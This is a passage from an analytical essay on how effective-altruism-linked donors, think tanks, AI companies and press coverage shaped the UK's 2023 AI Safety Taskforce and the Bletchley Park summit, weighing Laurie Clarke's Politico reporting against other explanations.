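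On 18 June, Hogarth became chair of the taskforce, reporting directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Sunak had announced the summit eleven days earlier, so Hogarth could have influenced that decision only as an essayist or informal adviser.

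### Clarke's investigation

In September 2023, a month before Bordelon's first story about Washington, Laurie Clarke reported in Politico that people sympathetic to effective altruism had helped to push existential risk up the British agenda. Part of her evidence was the Frontier AI Taskforce's choice of partners. The taskforce (2023) announced four main partnerships on 7 September, and Clarke found that donors from the movement had funded three of the organizations.

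- **CAIS** had Open Philanthropy as its main funder.
- **ARC Evals**, the model-testing group now called METR, belonged to a nonprofit that had received $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $3.25 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It had also received $1.25 million from FTX's foundation and promised to return it.
- **The Collective Intelligence Project**, which works on new ways of governing technology, had started with money that originally came from FTX.

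The fourth, Trail of Bits, is a cybersecurity firm. The taskforce later added partners, and Hogarth (2023) counted eleven by 30 October. The trade association techUK names nine in its *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*. At least five of the nine had taken money from the same donors, since the list also includes RAND and Redwood Research.

The taskforce said that Hendrycks and his team at CAIS would help it "interface with and enable the broader scientific community". The government had therefore chosen a group that had just collected signatures from scientists worried about AI as a link to scientists in general. This could easily have led ministers to think that the field was more alarmed than it was.

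Clarke also reported that Krueger, who was helping to plan the taskforce's research and says he initiated the extinction statement, had received $1 million from Open Philanthropy. Krueger's doctoral student Nitarshan Rajkumar had joined the technology department in April. Hogarth wrote in the taskforce's report that when he arrived in June, Rajkumar was the only frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants and had "materially influenced" much of its work on AI safety. But the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had recruited Rajkumar, and a student does not necessarily share his supervisor's opinions or funding.

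Clarke's best evidence of lobbying is a memo from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the London think tank that received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In July the think tank and the Centre for the Governance of AI had published a paper with employees of DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft on regulating frontier models, which explored licensing. According to the memo, the think tank presented the paper at No. 10 to Sunak's special advisers on AI and two senior officials from the technology department. Its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, was also arranging to work in the department on secondment one day a week before the summit.

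Matt Clifford, the head of a government research agency and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, openly recruited at an effective altruism conference in London, which Clarke dates to June. He encouraged anyone who cared about AI safety to consider joining the government or being seconded to it. He said that most people in policy did not know arguments most of the audience would find familiar, and were seldom persuaded by apocalyptic talk. An invitation from a senior adviser makes it hard to describe the recruits as infiltrators, but an official who recruits at one movement's conference will mostly hire people who already agree with it.

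Clarke made several errors. She called Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI a loan, gave Holden Karnofsky's first name as Harold and misnamed the Collective Intelligence Project. Her figure of $5.2 million for CAIS understated the funding because it left out Open Philanthropy's April 2023 grant. Her claim that effective altruists broadly want superintelligent AI "pursued at all costs" is a worse error, and it conflicts with the pause letter, which she attributed to a group linked to the movement. These errors don't undermine her account of the taskforce, because the government's report confirms the partners and appointments. But she did not identify a decision that would have gone differently without these people.

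### What the government and the think tanks replied

A government spokesperson disputed effective altruism's influence on AI policy and told Clarke that Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". This is a narrow denial, since an adviser can accept a movement's arguments about AI without belonging to it. The spokesperson also said the taskforce was working to secure the benefits of AI as well as manage its risks.

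Clarke's sources disagreed about whose interests the network served. Andrea Miotti of Conjecture, one of the companies Hogarth had invested in, said that mixing with the AI labs had made this branch of effective altruism "very subservient" to them, which he called regulatory capture. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy answered that people in the movement had been warning about AI before the current labs existed, and that many grantees were supporting strong regulation over the industry's objections. There were examples to support both views, since company employees had co-written the July paper and CAIS was backing legal liability for developers.

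Some of the unease came from within the field. Luke Kemp, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn co-founded and helps to fund, saw a push to place people from such groups in policymaking jobs and had told colleagues of his reservations. His colleague Haydn Belfield, who considers himself an effective altruist, replied to Clarke's argument. He said that think tanks like his had been petitioning the government for years about AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The government had become more receptive, but he was "not sure we've gotten any better at it" and thought the world had gotten worse.

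As a lobbyist accused of capturing the government, Belfield had a reason to understate his influence, but his point is sound. If the think tanks were pressing about as hard in 2021 as in 2023, their pressure can't explain why ministers changed their minds in 2023. Their earlier work may still have mattered, because when Downing Street suddenly wanted people who had thought about extreme risks from AI, these groups had experts to lend and a paper to present.

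### Companies, headlines and Sunak's ambitions

Sunak invited the heads of the three leading labs to Downing Street, so they did not need a think tank to reach him. According to TIME's two sources, the meeting began with a polite discussion of how AI could help the economy, and Sunak then surprised his visitors by raising the risks. If that is right, the executives were not lobbying him about the dangers of AI that day. But they had already warned about AI elsewhere, and Altman had asked the US Senate for licensing eight days before.

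The companies probably had more influence on the summit's subject. In June the government said the summit would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems". The 24 August announcement, published by Bletchley Park (2023), changed this to "especially at the frontier of development", and Clarke reported that by September the summit was to deal only with frontier AI. Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, argued that this framing made big technology companies seem indispensable, because they were the ones building such models. The narrowing followed the July briefing at No. 10, so the Centre for Long-Term Resilience may have contributed to it. But employees of the companies had written the same paper, so their influence cannot be separated from the think tank's.

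Security officials may also have wanted this focus. Three of the seven members of the taskforce's first advisory board worked in national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Bengio was another member. The taskforce explained its new name by citing the danger that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and make biological weapons, and it did not mention extinction. Security officials could have worried about those dangers without any influence from effective altruism.

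Sunak also wanted Britain to be influential in AI. Sanchez Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, expected him to pitch the country to Biden as the ideal hub for AI regulation. O'Malley (2023), in *What did the Bletchley AI summit actually achieve?*, saw the summit as an attempt to make Britain a major player in AI and to give Sunak a political legacy. Officials also used the summit announcement to promote Britain as a place for AI business, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic had opened London offices and that the data company Palantir would base its European AI development in Britain. The New Statesman described his strategy as using light regulation and government investment to attract the big AI companies, and a summit to make Britain a leader on AI rules.

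This ambition explains why Sunak chose a summit instead of a law. If his advisers had convinced him that extinction was an urgent danger, he would probably have considered the licensing that the July paper explored. Instead, he said in a speech a week before the summit ended that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, warned that this approach could leave Britain with little influence if the United States and the European Union agreed on stricter rules. But ambition doesn't explain his choice of subject, since he could have hosted world leaders on almost any topic and in an ordinary year probably would not have chosen this one.

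Press attention explains the choice of subject much better. Sanchez Graells thought that claims of an existential threat had "jolted" Sunak into action. IT Pro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) said that policymakers were "in a state of panic" after the extinction statement when Sunak announced his plans, eight days after CAIS published it. But he had discussed existential threats before the statement, and officials can hardly have begun planning a global summit in eight days. The headlines probably made an existing idea more attractive and gave him a reason to announce it then. CAIS had written its sentence to get those headlines, so the donors' money may have influenced London more through the newspapers than through the advisers whom Clarke investigated.

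### What Sunak got at Bletchley

*U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported in October that Sunak was pressing other governments to say that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". Critics called the guest list for his AI summit too narrow and the program too gloomy, but Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, thought he deserved credit for attempting global leadership. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and the guests included Vice President Kamala Harris, Altman and Musk, according to Gill's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*.

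According to the AI Safety Institute, which the taskforce became that month, 28 countries agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China. They also agreed to set up an expert panel modeled on the United Nations' climate panel, and Sunak announced a deal to test companies' models before release. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* lists both among the achievements he claimed. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, judged the progress limited but meaningful, and noted that the promise of early access to models came with few details.

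In June, Sunak announced that AI companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, but his staff were still working out what that meant. According to TIME, the government then asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let anyone who had them run a copy. The labs considered this unacceptable because the weights are their most valuable property. The government dropped its request and tested the models through a chat interface. Officials privately conceded that they should never have asked, and decided that good relations with the labs mattered more.

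### London and Washington

A small group of advisers could move policy faster in London because one person could act on their advice. Sunak could set up a taskforce, give it £100 million and put an outsider in charge without passing a law. The fellows in Washington advised individual members of Congress, none of whom could commit the government to anything. A fairer comparison is with the White House, where RAND supplied drafts for Biden's executive order. Biden signed it seven months after the pause letter and two days before the Bletchley summit opened, while Sunak announced the summit less than three months after the letter. But an order with reporting duties takes longer to write than a summit announcement. Sunak could also have moved just as fast on advice from the companies or his own officials, so his speed is weak evidence of how strong the network was.

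Advisers with technical knowledge were also scarcer in London. One doctoral student could influence a whole department because nobody else there had worked on frontier AI. Hogarth claimed that after eleven weeks his team had over 50 years of combined experience in the field, up from three when he arrived. Several of the new researchers had worked at CAIS, Redwood Research or the big labs. The people who knew the subject best mostly came from the network or the companies, so almost any government that wanted to hire quickly would have hired some of them.

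Britain's AI Safety Institute outlasted the alarm in Congress, surviving under the Labour government after Sunak lost the general election in July 2024. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, and TIME put its public funding at around ten times the budget of its American counterpart. But it could not compel companies to hand over a model or act on its findings, and it often kept its results private. Before the election, Labour had promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, but in September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was still calling for a comprehensive AI bill.
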